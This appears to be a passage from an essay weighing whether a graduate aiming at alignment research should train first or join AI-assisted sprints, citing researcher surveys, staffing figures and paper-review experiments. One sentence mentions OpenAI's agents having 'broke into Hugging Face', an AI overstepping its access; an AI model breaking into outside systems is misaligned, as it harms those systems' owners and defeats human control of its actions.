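If execution keeps taking less effort, a sprint will require little more than an idea. This is already nearly true of training out a failure that has several good benchmarks. People who could only run such projects would then have little to contribute. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents.

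Nobody had to make those trades, and people who build AI may overrate it. While OpenAI's agents improved, the time its staff spent on safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September. The increase came from new hires and transfers, and was fastest after the agents broke into Hugging Face. So making research easier to carry out hasn't yet reduced the demand for safety researchers at the company that measures it most closely, although a security crisis would increase demand anyway.

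The best evidence that taste is becoming more valuable is the failure of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. The agents had the labour and much of the money they needed, but nobody to tell them that an experiment was too small or a paper not good enough. The OpenAI researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra gave a similar account. They credited people with all the central ideas and said the models had helped to carry them out. Researchers like to credit themselves, so their account is weaker evidence than the rejected papers. The value of taste also depends on the kind of question, since the experienced researchers' ideas added nothing to Chen's runs.

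By November the account of the first stage had changed. Researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, as OpenAI's coding agent is now called. According to Infobae, one credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced slop.

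AI reviewers may show how models could acquire research taste. Their verdicts on the two rejected papers were mostly right, and if a model can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgments to train it. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the AI can tell good papers from bad would require a mix of both.

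Whether the graduate should train first depends heavily on when AI acquires good taste. Suppose that without AI, four years of training would make her 1.5 times as productive as someone who went straight into sprints. Suppose also that AI assistants quadruple the output of people with good taste and double everyone else's. She would then be three times as productive as the sprinter. In the earlier calculation, with a median of three years until human research stops being useful, she needed to be 2.4 times as productive, so training would be the better choice. If AI develops good taste sooner and the median falls to two years, she would need to be 3.7 times as productive, and sprinting would be better.

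The multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured them for alignment researchers. But Africa's eighteen months end in September 2027, about when her doctorate would begin, and OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028, during her first year. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the original authors start accepting the results before she has to decide, she will have much less reason to spend five years learning to choose questions.
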